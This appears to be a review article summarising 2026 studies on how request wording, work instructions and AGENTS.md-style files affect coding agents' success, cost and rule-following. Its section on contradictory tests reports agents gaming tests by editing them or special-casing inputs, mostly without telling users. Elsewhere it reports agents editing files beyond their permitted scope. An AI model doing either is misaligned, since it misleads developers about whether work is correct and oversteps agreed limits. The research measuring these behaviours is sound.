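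For the crashing search command, adding "Make it print no results and exit normally" is therefore likely to help far more than adding operating system details or using a more formal tone. Despite these averages, steps to reproduce may still be essential for a bug that appears only under unusual conditions.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Descriptions in SWE-Bench Pro come with a list of requirements that specifies the behaviour the hidden tests check, and the researchers merged this list into the text before dividing it up. If much of the list was classified as desired behaviour, removing that category took away unusually exact information about the tests. An ordinary sentence from a developer about the desired behaviour might then add less than 8 points. Missing function names probably don't explain the effect, because every version came with the list of required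 function names, if the task had one.

The style experiment tested only one casual style and left technical text unchanged, so it didn't measure the effect of typos in a file name or a garbled error message. A lack of statistical significance also doesn't prove that style has no effect. For DeepSeek V4 Pro on feature requests, the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 8.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

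The experiment did not include the strongest models. Kim, Gwon and colleagues note the absence of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, and newer models have appeared since. A stronger model might be better at inferring the desired behaviour from the code, but it can't infer a choice that depends only on what the user wants, so some loss would probably remain.

An earlier benchmark, *Saving SWE-Bench* by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, also turned task descriptions into the kind of requests developers send to agents. According to Kim, Gwon and colleagues, its rewriting changed several properties of a description at once. A difference in scores could therefore come from style, missing information or both.

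### Requirements that arrive during the work

The requests in RealSWE stay incomplete for the whole run, but in practice a developer can look at the agent's work and add what was missing. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) simulates this exchange on 75 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSWE and a set of refactoring tasks (which reorganise code without changing what it does). A language model plays the user, starting with a vague request, then inspecting the agent's code and revealing further requirements one at a time. The researchers modelled it on the most common type of user in SWE-chat, a senior developer who writes short messages and repeatedly corrects details.

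Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it had the full description at the start, but 26.7% with the simulated user. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. The average cost of a run more than doubled for Opus 4.8, to $11.80, and more than tripled for GPT-5.5, to $9.84.

Another part of the experiment casts doubt on what looks like strong evidence against giving requirements gradually. The researchers also tried a neutral user who was not told to hold anything back. In a published example, this user gives the agent a full specification in the first message and accepts the first version of the code.

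| Model | Full description at the start | Neutral user | User who reveals requirements gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 20.0% |

The last column covers only one of the two models that played the user, so its figures differ slightly from those above. For Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, most of the loss already occurred with the neutral user. Gradual disclosure lowered their scores by only another 6.6 and 4.0 points, and with 75 runs per figure, differences of that size could be due to chance.

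The larger loss must have other sources. One is probably that the agent reads the simulated user's version of the task description instead of the original, and that version can leave out a detail that the tests check. When GPT-5.5 labelled the failed runs, about 12% of the labels were for requirements the user had never passed on, roughly a third were for requirements the agent had received earlier but never implemented, and another third were for technical bugs. Opus 4.8 also solved more of the tasks when GPT-5.5 played the user (30.7%) than when Claude Opus 4.7 did (22.7%).

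The better agents did learn what the user wanted. The final code from GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 addressed more than 90% of the goals on average, according to Sonnet 4.6, which scored all the code, including its own. Most of their runs still failed because the tests require every detail to be right. SWE-Interact therefore tests how agents handle long, changing work as much as how they respond to wording, and the drops in performance resemble those in the chains of requests described earlier.

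### Requirements that nobody states

Users also leave things out because they consider them obvious. In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) studied such omissions in 163 real bug reports and feature requests for Python and Java projects. They kept the original text and used the developers' discussion and solution to identify what was missing, finding between four and five omitted points per task.

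In one task, the data-cleaning program OpenRefine removes spaces at the ends of values when it imports a tab-separated file, even if the user has turned off the option to do so. The same code also imports comma-separated files. The bug report doesn't say that those imports must keep working as before, but an agent that changes the shared code could break them.

Six models in three harnesses solved an average of 31.5% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol compared each failed run with the reference requirements and plan to identify the earliest stage at which the agent went wrong. The most common classification for most combinations of model and harness was a missed or misunderstood requirement, which accounted for 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs. Poor planning accounted for 5.5% to 17.8%. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol's classification in 46 of 50 failures.

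On LoLBench, by contrast, whose requests are long, detailed proposals, misunderstanding the request accounted for only about 6% of the blame. The two studies assign blame differently, but the gap fits the idea that agents misunderstand requests mainly when the requests leave something out.

Zhou and colleagues' method probably exaggerates the share of failures due to missed requirements. A run with both a missed requirement and a coding mistake counts only as a missed requirement, because understanding the request comes first. The reference list of requirements also comes from a finished solution, so some of them may have been hard to foresee. Most importantly, the researchers did not give agents the missing requirements and run the tasks again. RealSWE did add and remove information, so it is better evidence that the information itself affects the results.

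The harness may affect which kinds of mistakes an agent makes. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved about 40% of the tasks in both Codex and Claude Code, but it missed requirements in 26.4% of runs in Codex and 40.5% in Claude Code. It made more coding mistakes in Codex. Developers would not see this difference from the resolution rate alone, but they might need to write their requests differently for each harness.

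### The same request with rewritten code

In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) kept the request unchanged and rewrote the code so that it looked different but behaved the same. For example, a program swapped the two branches of a condition or renamed variables. Some changes were deliberate distractions, such as an unused function named after a term in the bug report.

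The group chose 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro and tested four models in two harnesses. Each pairing of model and harness ran every task 20 times with the original code and 20 times with rewritten code, using a different rewrite each time, for a total of 17,280 runs. The repeated runs on the original code provide a baseline that many studies of wording lack.

Four models, each run in two harnesses on two benchmarks, gave 16 comparisons. Success rates fell in 13 of them, by at most 6.7 points, and 6 of those drops were significant. Costs rose in more of the comparisons, by up to 23% in successful runs. One agent searched for a keyword from the bug report and was misled by the planted text. Another blamed a failed test on a harmless change to the code and submitted a faulty fix. Some agents looked at the project's history, noticed the strange edits and undid them.

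A model's robustness also depended on the harness. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost only 0.2 points in mini-SWE-agent, the smallest loss of the four models, but 5.2 points in OpenCode, the largest. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest loss of all in mini-SWE-agent, 6.7 points, but lost less than any other model in OpenCode. The exact order of the models is uncertain, since three tasks account for about two-thirds of that 6.7-point loss. But a developer can't assume that a model that was robust in one harness will be robust in another. RealSWE tested every model in a single harness, so its results may not hold in others.

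More thorough rewriting lowers scores more. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) transformed the whole project and reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. More than 80% of the agents' extra actions went into exploring the project and finding the right code. The study concludes that agents rely on familiar features of well-known projects, which would make their scores on such projects too high. Mahmud and colleagues typically altered only about 7% of the lines, which may be why they found smaller losses.

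An analysis of existing runs also suggests that wording matters less than the code. In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) analyzed 45,769 tasks that Qwen3-Coder-480B had attempted, usually several times. They tried to predict success from features of the human fix, the project and the request, such as the request's sentence complexity and ambiguous pronouns. Given one solved and one unsolved task, their best predictions rated the solved one as more likely to succeed about 86% of the time. The strongest predictors were how scattered the fix was and the size of the project.

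Features of the request stood out only for tasks of medium difficulty. This is plausible because the agent solved half of the tasks in every run and a third in none, leaving few borderline tasks where wording could change the result. But the study compared different tasks, not different wordings of the same task, and a task with an unclear description may also be difficult for other reasons.

### Why paraphrases matter more on some tasks

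The style of the request made almost no difference in RealSWE, but Rabanser and colleagues found that paraphrasing general-assistant questions made several models considerably less accurate. Both results can be right, because the agent can recover different information from its surroundings in each experiment.

A general-assistant question often states each fact only once. If a paraphrase blurs a date or a name, the agent may search for the wrong thing and find nothing that reveals the mistake. A coding agent can check the request against function names, existing tests and error messages. If someone types "serach command", the project probably contains only one command that fits. The contrast between HumanEval and LiveCodeBench supports this explanation, since repeated information protected models against changes to the prompt even when they had no tools.

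This also explains why omitting the desired behaviour does more harm than omitting other details. An agent can look up the operating system and often reproduce a failure by running the program. It can't learn from the code what the user wants instead, and the existing code may well do the opposite.

The paraphrases also differed. In RealSWE, human reviewers and a second model checked that the rewriting preserved the information, and all technical text stayed unchanged. The paraphrases used by Rabanser and colleagues included typos, and at least one changed the facts, so part of the measured loss may come from changed information.

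None of these experiments gave the same agents both kinds of task with the same kind of paraphrase, so the explanation based on repeated information remains untested. Rewording could also help on some tasks and hurt on others, leaving an average effect of zero. RealSWE has three runs per version, which would be enough for Zhao's test for such effects, but the published analysis compares only average differences. It supports the claim that a casual tone does little harm overall, but a particular rewording could still change the result of an individual task.

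## Experiments that tell the agent how to work

A work instruction, such as "think carefully" or "compare several approaches", is worth adding only if it makes the agent succeed more often or lowers the cost of a run. In experiments, general advice of this kind has done little to raise success rates. Work instructions have had large effects on cost, smaller effects on how much code the agent changes, and, when the tests are wrong, a large effect on whether the agent games them.

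### Eighteen wordings of the same tasks

*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) tested seven models on 24 small programming tasks in up to 18 wordings, for a total of 4,644 runs. Weinberger and Hozez, who both work for the company PointFive, registered their hypotheses and thresholds before looking at any results and used hidden tests to grade the runs.

One task is to fix a function that returns the discount amount instead of the reduced price. The plain request names the one file the agent may change, gives an example of correct output and the command that runs the tests, and ends with "Stop when the tests pass." Most of the other wordings add a sentence or two to that request.

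The main measure is how much reasoning text a model generates before it acts, compared with how much the same model generates for the plain request in the same harness and on the same task. For each of six open-weight models, Weinberger and Hozez retested the three additions to the request that had increased reasoning most, using eight new tasks. They also retested an instruction to work efficiently.

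| Added instruction, in short | Models retested | Reasoning relative to the plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Develop several approaches, compare them, implement the best | 6 | 2.4 to 7.4 times |
| Clean up nearby code if you see the opportunity | 2 | 3.1 to 4.3 times |
| Think very deeply and verify your reasoning repeatedly | 5 | 1.6 to 2.2 times |
| Keep checking until you are certain beyond doubt | 2 | 1.5 to 1.9 times |
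| Make the smallest sufficient change and stop when the criteria pass | 6 | 0.5 to 1.2 times |

The rows with two models include only the models that had reacted most strongly, so they overstate the effect on a typical model. Rewording the whole task made almost no difference.

The content of these instructions mattered more than their exact wording. In a follow-up with three models, the "several approaches", "think deeply" and "certain" instructions each increased reasoning in all four paraphrases tested, while extra text of the same length did not. Wording still affected the size of the increase, as a concise request for several approaches tripled reasoning and a wordy one multiplied it by 6.7.

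Kimi K3 reasoned 16.6 times as much when asked for several approaches, but the ratio is this large only because the model normally reasoned so little on these tasks. It added much less reasoning than the older Kimi models did.

None of this extra thought helped agents succeed. They completed 96.5% of runs when given the plain request and 95.2% when asked for several approaches. In 225 matched comparisons, the plain request did better in 26, the request for several approaches in 13, and the rest were tied.

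Adding either of two instructions to the request led agents to edit files outside the permitted scope in 5–8% of runs, compared with almost none otherwise. One allowed the agent to clean up nearby code, and the other told it to ask no questions and do whatever was necessary. Both were in tension with the user's existing limit on which files the agent could edit. Claude Sonnet 5, tested separately, stayed within scope in all 162 runs.

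### Where the extra work goes

To see what the added reasoning contained, Weinberger and Hozez had a language model label 2,801 runs without showing it which wording each agent had received. Agents asked for several approaches typically considered three or four more, discarded about three and implemented one. Agents told to think deeply wrote 2.2 times as much but produced no more hypotheses or checks, and hardly any more evidence.

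When asked for certainty, agents rechecked facts they had already settled and made about two more tool calls after the tests had passed. One agent re-ran a passing test suite six times. The effect was largest for Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, where output rose about fourfold (with a wide 95% interval, from 1.4 to 8.6 times) and cost per success rose 2.7-fold.

The labels are rough. A second model often disagreed with the first, though less often about discarded approaches and repeated checks.

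In the paper, runs with the most repeated checking cost 18 times as much as runs with none, but this comparison pools runs from two harnesses, Claude Code and Pi. Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per success as Pi, the smaller harness, and used half its tool calls for tests. If most of the heavy checking happened in Claude Code, much of the 18-fold gap comes from the harness rather than from the checking.

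### Cost per successful task

Weinberger and Hozez propose measuring cost per successful task, because a cheap run is of little use if it fails. This measure is the average cost of a run divided by the success rate. If each attempt is independent, it equals the average total a developer would pay to repeat a task until it succeeds.

Suppose a run costs $1 with the plain request and succeeds 80% of the time. Each success then costs $1 ÷ 0.8, or $1.25. If an added instruction raises the cost of a run to $1.50 and the success rate to 90%, each success costs $1.67. An instruction lowers the cost per success only if it raises the success rate by a larger factor than it raises the cost of a run.

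This is why we can learn so little about hard tasks from the results on easy ones. When agents already succeed 96.5% of the time, preventing every remaining failure would multiply the success rate by only 1.036. Any instruction that adds more than 3.6% to the cost would therefore look wasteful, even if it worked perfectly.

The measure also leaves out any cost of a failure beyond the price of the run. If each failure in the example also takes $20 of a developer's time, the plain request costs $6.25 per success and the longer one $3.89, which reverses the ranking. The second calculation matters more for someone who runs agents unattended, because a failure may go unnoticed for a while.

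### When stopping early causes failures

On well-specified tasks, telling the agent to make the smallest change and stop did no measurable harm, and it halved the amount of reasoning one model, GLM-5.2, did.

The instruction did cause trouble on a task with an ambiguous specification. Claude Sonnet 5 failed the hidden tests in three of five runs with this instruction and in none of five with the plain request. By Fisher's exact test, a gap that large would arise by chance about 17% of the time, so the counts alone are weak evidence. The trajectories are stronger evidence. In the failed runs, the agent stopped because the visible tests passed, and it never opened the project's requirements file, which settled the ambiguity.

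Weinberger and Hozez therefore recommend that an efficiency instruction still require the agent to look through the project when the specification is incomplete. Here the agent could have looked up the answer, but the instruction discouraged it from doing so, whereas in the experiments on missing information it usually had no way to find out what the user wanted.

### Harder tasks

All 24 tasks involve fewer than four files, and hardly any require a choice between designs, where comparing approaches would seem most useful. The researchers used one set of runs to identify combinations of model and task that were hard with the plain request, then checked those combinations on another set. In the second set, the plain request succeeded 98.3% of the time, and asking for several approaches added only 0.4 points. The gain was larger, from 80.5% to 85.3%, when they used the same runs to select combinations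 where the plain request succeeded less than 90% of the time and to measure the gain. But many of those combinations had only looked hard because of a few unlucky runs.

They also ran a separate test on hard tasks, but it varied reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks, rather than the wording. It used 25 tasks from SWE-bench Verified whose human-written fixes changed at least two files and at least 40 lines. The average cost of a run in this table can be calculated from the other two columns.

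| Model and effort | Tasks solved | Average cost of a run | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, low | 12 of 25 | $0.84 | $1.76 |
| Sonnet 5, high | 19 of 25 | $1.76 | $2.32 |
| Sonnet 5, highest | 17 of 25 | $2.04 | $3.00 |
| Opus 5, low | 17 of 25 | $0.51 | $0.75 |
| Opus 5, high | 18 of 25 | $1.36 | $1.89 |
| Opus 5, highest | 16 of 25 | $2.32 | $3.62 |

Higher effort had no clear effect on Opus 5's results. At high effort, Sonnet 5 solved every task it had solved at low effort, plus seven more (p = 0.016). The researchers' planned comparison, between the highest effort setting and low, showed no significant difference, and only three of its six gains recurred in a second run. Low effort has the lowest cost per solved task for Sonnet 5. A developer who needs the seven extra tasks solved would find high effort worth the extra cost, but switching to Opus 5 at low effort would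 be cheaper.

A few smaller experiments tested work instructions in settings where agents have more room to improve. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4 attempted 80 terminal tasks with and without an instruction to research, plan, implement and then verify. At low effort, it solved the same number of tasks either way, but the instruction raised the cost by 56%. At medium effort, it solved eight tasks only with the instruction and four only without it, and at high effort the counts were five and two, with little change in cost. Both net gains are small enough to be due to chance.

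Planning advice did no better in two other studies. Orlanski and colleagues saw no clear gain from it on SlopCodeBench. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), general advice about planning, checking and revising raised accepted results on program-verification tasks from 15 to 16 out of 31.

In *agentic testing*, the programmer Dan Luu (2026) ran the most extensive test of a single demanding task. He asked GPT-5.6 Sol to implement the Zstandard compression format in the programming language Rust. He compared 25 added instructions with no addition at all, using 80 runs of each at two levels of effort. Most of the instructions named a technique or tool for testing code or proving it correct, while "Make no mistakes" had no visible effect. No addition stood out, and the plain request scored above average.

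From reading the runs, Luu suggests this happened because agents told to use a technique mostly wrote the tests they would have written anyway, or applied the technique where bugs were unlikely. Agents told to write tests first wrote twice as many tests but still did worse than average. Some of those tests fed identical data into all four parts of a stream, so they couldn't detect that the parts were in the wrong order.

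Agents scored highest with Luu's own short list of instructions for predicting likely mistakes and designing checks that would expose them. This finding is worth following up but still tentative, because the top score among about 30 conditions could be due to chance, and agents ignored part of the list.

### Ninety builds of one application

Effort made a much clearer difference in *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, 2026). Agents built the same web application 90 times from one detailed specification. The application was a shared board where a team posts and rearranges cards. One person checked 14 features of each build and reported the symptoms of any failure to the agent. A build counted as perfect on the first try if it needed no reports.

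The central comparison used Claude Opus 4.7, with six builds in each condition:

| Addition | Perfect on first try, high effort | Perfect on first try, extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Browser-testing tool | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Full design prompt | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| One-paragraph design prompt | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Across the first three rows, extra-high effort raised the share of perfect builds from 28% to 89% and cut corrections from 16 to 3. It raised the median cost by 9% to 29%, depending on the row. Most of the failures it prevented were in installing the software or packaging it to run on another machine.

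The design prompts were instructions to make the interface polished and modern. They raised the average rating for looks from 3 out of 5 to almost 5, and the single-paragraph version worked as well as the full prompt. Mehta concludes that they improved appearance without improving function, and the average functional score barely changed. But that score gives two points out of three to a feature that works after one correction, so it hides most first-try failures.

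The design prompts lowered first-try success. Effort had the larger effect in the first three rows, but the two effects were the same size across all 48 builds. Extra-high effort raised the number of perfect builds from 6 of 24 to 17 of 24, and a design prompt lowered it from 17 to 6.

Extra interface code explains part of the drop in reliability. Agents with a design prompt wrote far more of it, and one of them traced a broken drag-and-drop feature to a blur effect it had added for looks. But the builds with the short prompt were run several weeks after the others, and something else may have changed in between. At extra-high effort, three of the six short-prompt builds failed at packaging, which has no obvious connection with appearance. The study also covers only one application. And a request for polish changes what the agent is asked to build as well as how it works, so a drop in reliability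 is less surprising than it would be after an instruction like "think carefully".

### When the tests contradict the specification

Wording has its largest measured effect on how often agents cheat on tests. An agent that can't pass a test honestly may edit the test, or write code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often this happens by changing tests so that they contradict the task's specification or each other. For example, a test may require the code to classify 7 as not prime when the specification states that it is prime. Any run that passes has therefore violated the specification.

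They tried four wordings on 103 contest problems with contradictory tests. All four told the model to follow the specification and not to modify the tests. These are the rates of gaming for the two loosest wordings and the strictest:

| What the wording adds | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass all tests | over 85% | over 85% |
| Nothing | over 85% | over 85% |
| If a test is flawed, stop and explain; don't shape the code to pass it | 1% | 33% |

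On the original, solvable problems, the four wordings gave no significant difference in success. An ordinary benchmark would therefore have missed the effect entirely.

"Gaming" is a harsh word for some of this. A model told to follow the specification and pass all the tests can't do both. The strict wording specifies which matters more, so it gives the model information about what the user wants as well as how to work.

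The strict wording did much less on larger tasks. With contradictory tests in SWE-bench projects, it lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. In a large project, a model can mistake the false test for a real requirement. In one run, Opus 4.1 kept an outdated setting it was supposed to replace and justified this as backward compatibility.

Letting the model end the run by flagging the task for a human worked better. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less. The exact rates on these larger tasks are uncertain because some of the altered test files were broken. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) later excluded 54 of 348 tasks in one half of the set and 66 of 348 in the other for this reason.

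Models from 2026 differ widely in how often they game tests that conflict with their instructions. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested agents on 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The instructions were to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but they also said that the task counted as accepted when all tests passed. GPT-5.6 Sol gamed the tests in 86% of runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never did. The three models that gamed the tests recognised the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time but clearly told the user about it only 27% of the time.

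Ozer and Nti then added one sentence saying that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test. Gaming stopped in all 280 runs, across seven models. The tasks were tiny and the contradiction was obvious, so the SWE-bench results better indicate what such a sentence would achieve in a large project.

The Claude models' record isn't clean everywhere either. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found that Sonnet 5.5 gamed 21.7% of ImpossibleBench's contest problems. On a set of 60 tasks, adding one sentence against special-casing the tests cut the number gamed from 22 to 1.

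Gaming also distorts measurements of what models can do. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted gamed runs as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR believes the exact wording of its task instructions can influence how often a model games a task.

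## Experiments with instruction files such as AGENTS.md

Ozer and Nti added one sentence that stopped agents from gaming contradictory tests. A developer who types such a sentence into a request has to remember to include it in the next one too. If the developer puts it in an instruction file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, the harness loads it at the start of every session. But the sentence then also applies to tasks the developer didn't anticipate, and it may become false as the code changes.

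### What developers write in these files

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) reports an October 2026 census of 22,854 popular and recently active GitHub projects. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in their top folder, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular. The median project's instructions were 818 words long, but one project in ten had more than 3,000 words.

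In the average project, 52.6% of the statements were rules, 29.8% described the project, and 17.6% were references, such as commands and pointers to other documents. Most projects had rules about code conventions, building the software and how the agent should work. About half of the projects (49.7%) had a rule that the agent must verify its work before declaring it done. More than three-quarters had at least one prohibition, though prohibitions made up about 16% of all directives. Developers gave no reason for 74% of their directives, so an agent has little basis for judging whether a rule fits an unusual case.

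Different projects also have opposite rules. Among those with rules on commit messages (the notes that accompany each recorded change), 7.5% forbid crediting an AI and about half as many require it, so an agent has to read the file to know what a project expects.

Language models sorted the statements, and Zarzycki checked 60 by hand. They agreed on whether a statement was a rule or a description 82–83% of the time, but on its subject only 43–50% of the time. The finding that about half the statements are rules is therefore more reliable than any figure for what the rules are about.

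Some projects have several instruction files with conflicting guidance. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) compared 386 pairs of matching sections from different files in the same project and found divergent guidance in 16.1%. In the location-tracking program Dawarich, for example, AGENTS.md has agents check JavaScript with the formatter Prettier, while CLAUDE.md requires a different one, Biome. Two developers who use different agents could reformat each other's code.

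### Effects on success, cost and time

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of runs with and without an instruction file. It covers 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose projects have no such files, and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written one. Four agents attempted each task once without a file and once with a file that a model had generated using the agent's own set-up command. On the new tasks, the agents also made an attempt with the developers' file.

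Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents*, measured only speed and token use. They had Codex recreate 124 changes of at most 100 lines each, taken from ten projects, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. They inspected 50 of the results to make sure the agent had done real work, but did not test whether the code was correct.

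Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code on 15 tasks and Codex on 17, with three runs per condition. The conditions were no file, the whole AGENTS.md in the agent's context, and a set of topic pages the agent could open as needed. The table leaves out the topic pages, which made no significant difference to success either.

| Comparison with no file | Change in success | Change in cost or time |
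|---|---|---|
| Generated file, SWE-bench Lite (Gloaguen and colleagues) | −0.5 points | Cost up 20% |
| Generated file, new tasks (Gloaguen and colleagues) | −2 points | Cost up 23% |
| Developers' file, new tasks (Gloaguen and colleagues) | +2.4 points | Cost up about 19% |
| Developers' file, Claude Code (Khatri) | +2.2 points | No significant change |
| Developers' file, Codex (Khatri) | −2.0 points | No significant change |
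| Developers' file, Codex (Lulla and colleagues) | Not measured | Median time down 29%, output tokens down 17% |

None of the changes in success is statistically significant. But in Gloaguen and colleagues' data, files written by developers did significantly better than generated ones (p = 0.038), so teams that use an agent-written AGENTS.md unedited have the least reason to expect a benefit.

Instruction files may still have a modest benefit. Khatri calculates that an experiment with 17 tasks would detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues tested enough tasks to suggest that a large average effect is unlikely, but their results are still consistent with a gain of a few points.

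*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did find a large gain, with rules raising success by 13.8 points on a selected subset of tasks. But randomly chosen rules helped as much as expert-curated ones, so the gain can't have come from good advice about the project. When the researchers tested rules individually, only prohibitions helped. The result may not hold for tasks in general, and it gives a team little guidance on which rules to write.

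### Why one study found savings and another found higher costs

Earlier studies disagreed even when they used very similar agents, so the difference in agents that Khatri suggests as the reason can't be the whole explanation. Lulla and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, which wrote less with an instruction file. One of Gloaguen and colleagues' four agents was Codex with the closely related GPT-5.2, which wrote more with the developers' files. It generated 20% more reasoning and took slightly more steps (13.6 instead of 12.1). Its cost rose from $0.38 to $0.54 per task, a much larger increase than the 6% to 15% for the other three agents.

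Part of the difference comes from what was measured. A file adds text that the model has to read at every step, which raises the cost even if the agent writes less. Lulla and colleagues found that agents with a file finished faster and wrote less, but the median number of input tokens rose by about 3%, so their results don't show that the runs cost less.

The files differed too. Lulla and colleagues kept only projects whose file covered conventions, architecture and a description of the project, which ruled out most of the candidates. Gloaguen and colleagues accepted any file the developers had committed, and the shortest had 24 words. Fuller files might save more work, and Lulla and colleagues speculate that a description of the project's structure spares the agent some exploration. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by counting the steps before an agent first opened a file that the human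 fix had changed. Files with an overview did not reduce the number of steps for any of the four agents. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps because it searched for the instruction file and read it several times, although the text was already in its context.

The instructions in the file probably matter more. Agents given a file ran more tests and searched and read more of the code. They also used the tools named in the file. For example, they called the Python package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Instructions to be thorough therefore lead agents to do more work, but on these tasks the extra work rarely turned a failure into a success.

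A warning can have the opposite effect. The AGENTS.md of opshin, a compiler in Khatri's study, contains a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7, and the average run took 34 minutes instead of 45. The comparison covers only five tasks, and the result could be due to chance (p = 0.125). In another project, whose tests are fast, runs took slightly longer with a file. But the opshin result makes sense, because an agent can list a project's folders in a second, but without a warning it can learn that the tests are slow only by waiting for them. In the experiments with requests, too, the most useful information was what the agent could not find out for itself.

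These studies may miss some benefits of instruction files for two reasons. First, a language model given the finished change wrote the descriptions for Gloaguen and colleagues' 138 new tasks and all of Lulla and colleagues' tasks, so the requests were unusually complete and left less for the file to add. Second, hidden tests check what the code does, while many rules concern style, commit messages and other things outside the tests. An instruction file might therefore reduce the share of passing patches that maintainers reject, which METR put at about half, without changing the resolution rate. None of these studies measured whether this happens.

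Instruction files often contained nothing that would help with the tasks agents failed. Khatri examined runs that failed by only a few tests and attributed the failures to a lack of skill, not of knowledge about the project. In one run, the agent's code was supposed to renew a login token before it expired, but it waited for a rejection and then tried again. A rule about renewing tokens early would have helped, but a developer who foresaw the need for it would have put it in the request.

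### How often agents obey

An agent that appears to follow a rule might have done the same thing without it. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each. They distributed the rules among the system prompt, the project's instruction file, the user's requests, and the descriptions of tools and skills (reusable sets of instructions). Twelve models attempted every task three times. The researchers also ran tasks with a rule left out, to distinguish following the rule from what models do by default.

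The models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules that applied, with Claude Opus 4.7 highest. Every model did 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points worse on rules that went against default behaviour. Even at the top rate, an agent with 20 applicable rules would break about three per task.

The exact rates depend on the judge. Of the verdicts, 87% involved a language model, and a different judge agreed with the original on only 62% of a small sample. The gap between default and non-default rules is more trustworthy because it also appeared, and was larger, among the rules that a program could check without a language model.

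The main test did not compare the same rule in different places, so it can't show whether a rule works better in AGENTS.md than in the request. A smaller pilot did, using four pairs of contradictory rules. The researchers put the two rules in different places, then swapped them, and recorded which one the agent followed. Across 916 runs with nine older models, the system prompt, the project file and the user's request tied for the greatest influence, followed by tool descriptions and then skill descriptions. The models did not simply obey whatever came last in the context, or the user's request would have ranked first alone. The tie is an average across models, and the order differed for three of the nine.

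### Length, position and contradictions

Advice on instruction files is often about their form, such as keeping them short and putting important rules first. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested this advice in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instruction file required every new or changed function to begin with the comment `// @tracked`, a rule no agent would follow by accident. Without the file, none of 1,669 functions had the comment.

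| What McMillan varied | Share of functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| File length: 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60%, 65%, 68%, 64% |
| Position of the rule, in five places from top to bottom | 68%, 63%, 64%, 64%, 62% |
| Number of instruction files: one, two and four | 68%, 68%, 62% |
| Contradictory rule in a second file: absent and present | 64%, 64% |

None of these differences was significant. There is fairly strong evidence that length and contradiction make little difference, but position and the number of files could still have effects of up to about six points. The result for contradictions is surprising because the second file told the agent not to add comments of this kind inside functions.

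Compliance depended much more on the task than on the instruction file. Agents added the comment to 71% of functions when they built an analytics page from scratch, but to only 45% when they reorganised an existing sidebar. The sidebar was the only task that mainly involved changing existing code, so it isn't clear that working on existing code caused the lower rate.

One trivial rule can't represent all rules. Adding a comment is easy and doesn't affect whether the program works, so an agent may skip it more readily than a rule it must follow to finish the task. But the rule is so simple that misunderstanding can't explain the agents' failures.

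### Fading obedience within a session

McMillan also noticed that agents followed the rule less often as a session went on. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6% on average. At that rate, an agent that starts with an 80% chance of adding the comment (odds of 4 to 1) would have about a 69% chance (2.2 to 1) after ten more functions.

Compliance followed very different patterns across the tasks in that average. When agents built a login system, it dipped and then recovered, with no overall decline. When they built the analytics page, it fell steeply. In that page's component files, the comment appeared in 98% of the first three functions but in 14% of those after the fifteenth. In files that defined whole pages, the rate stayed high throughout the session.

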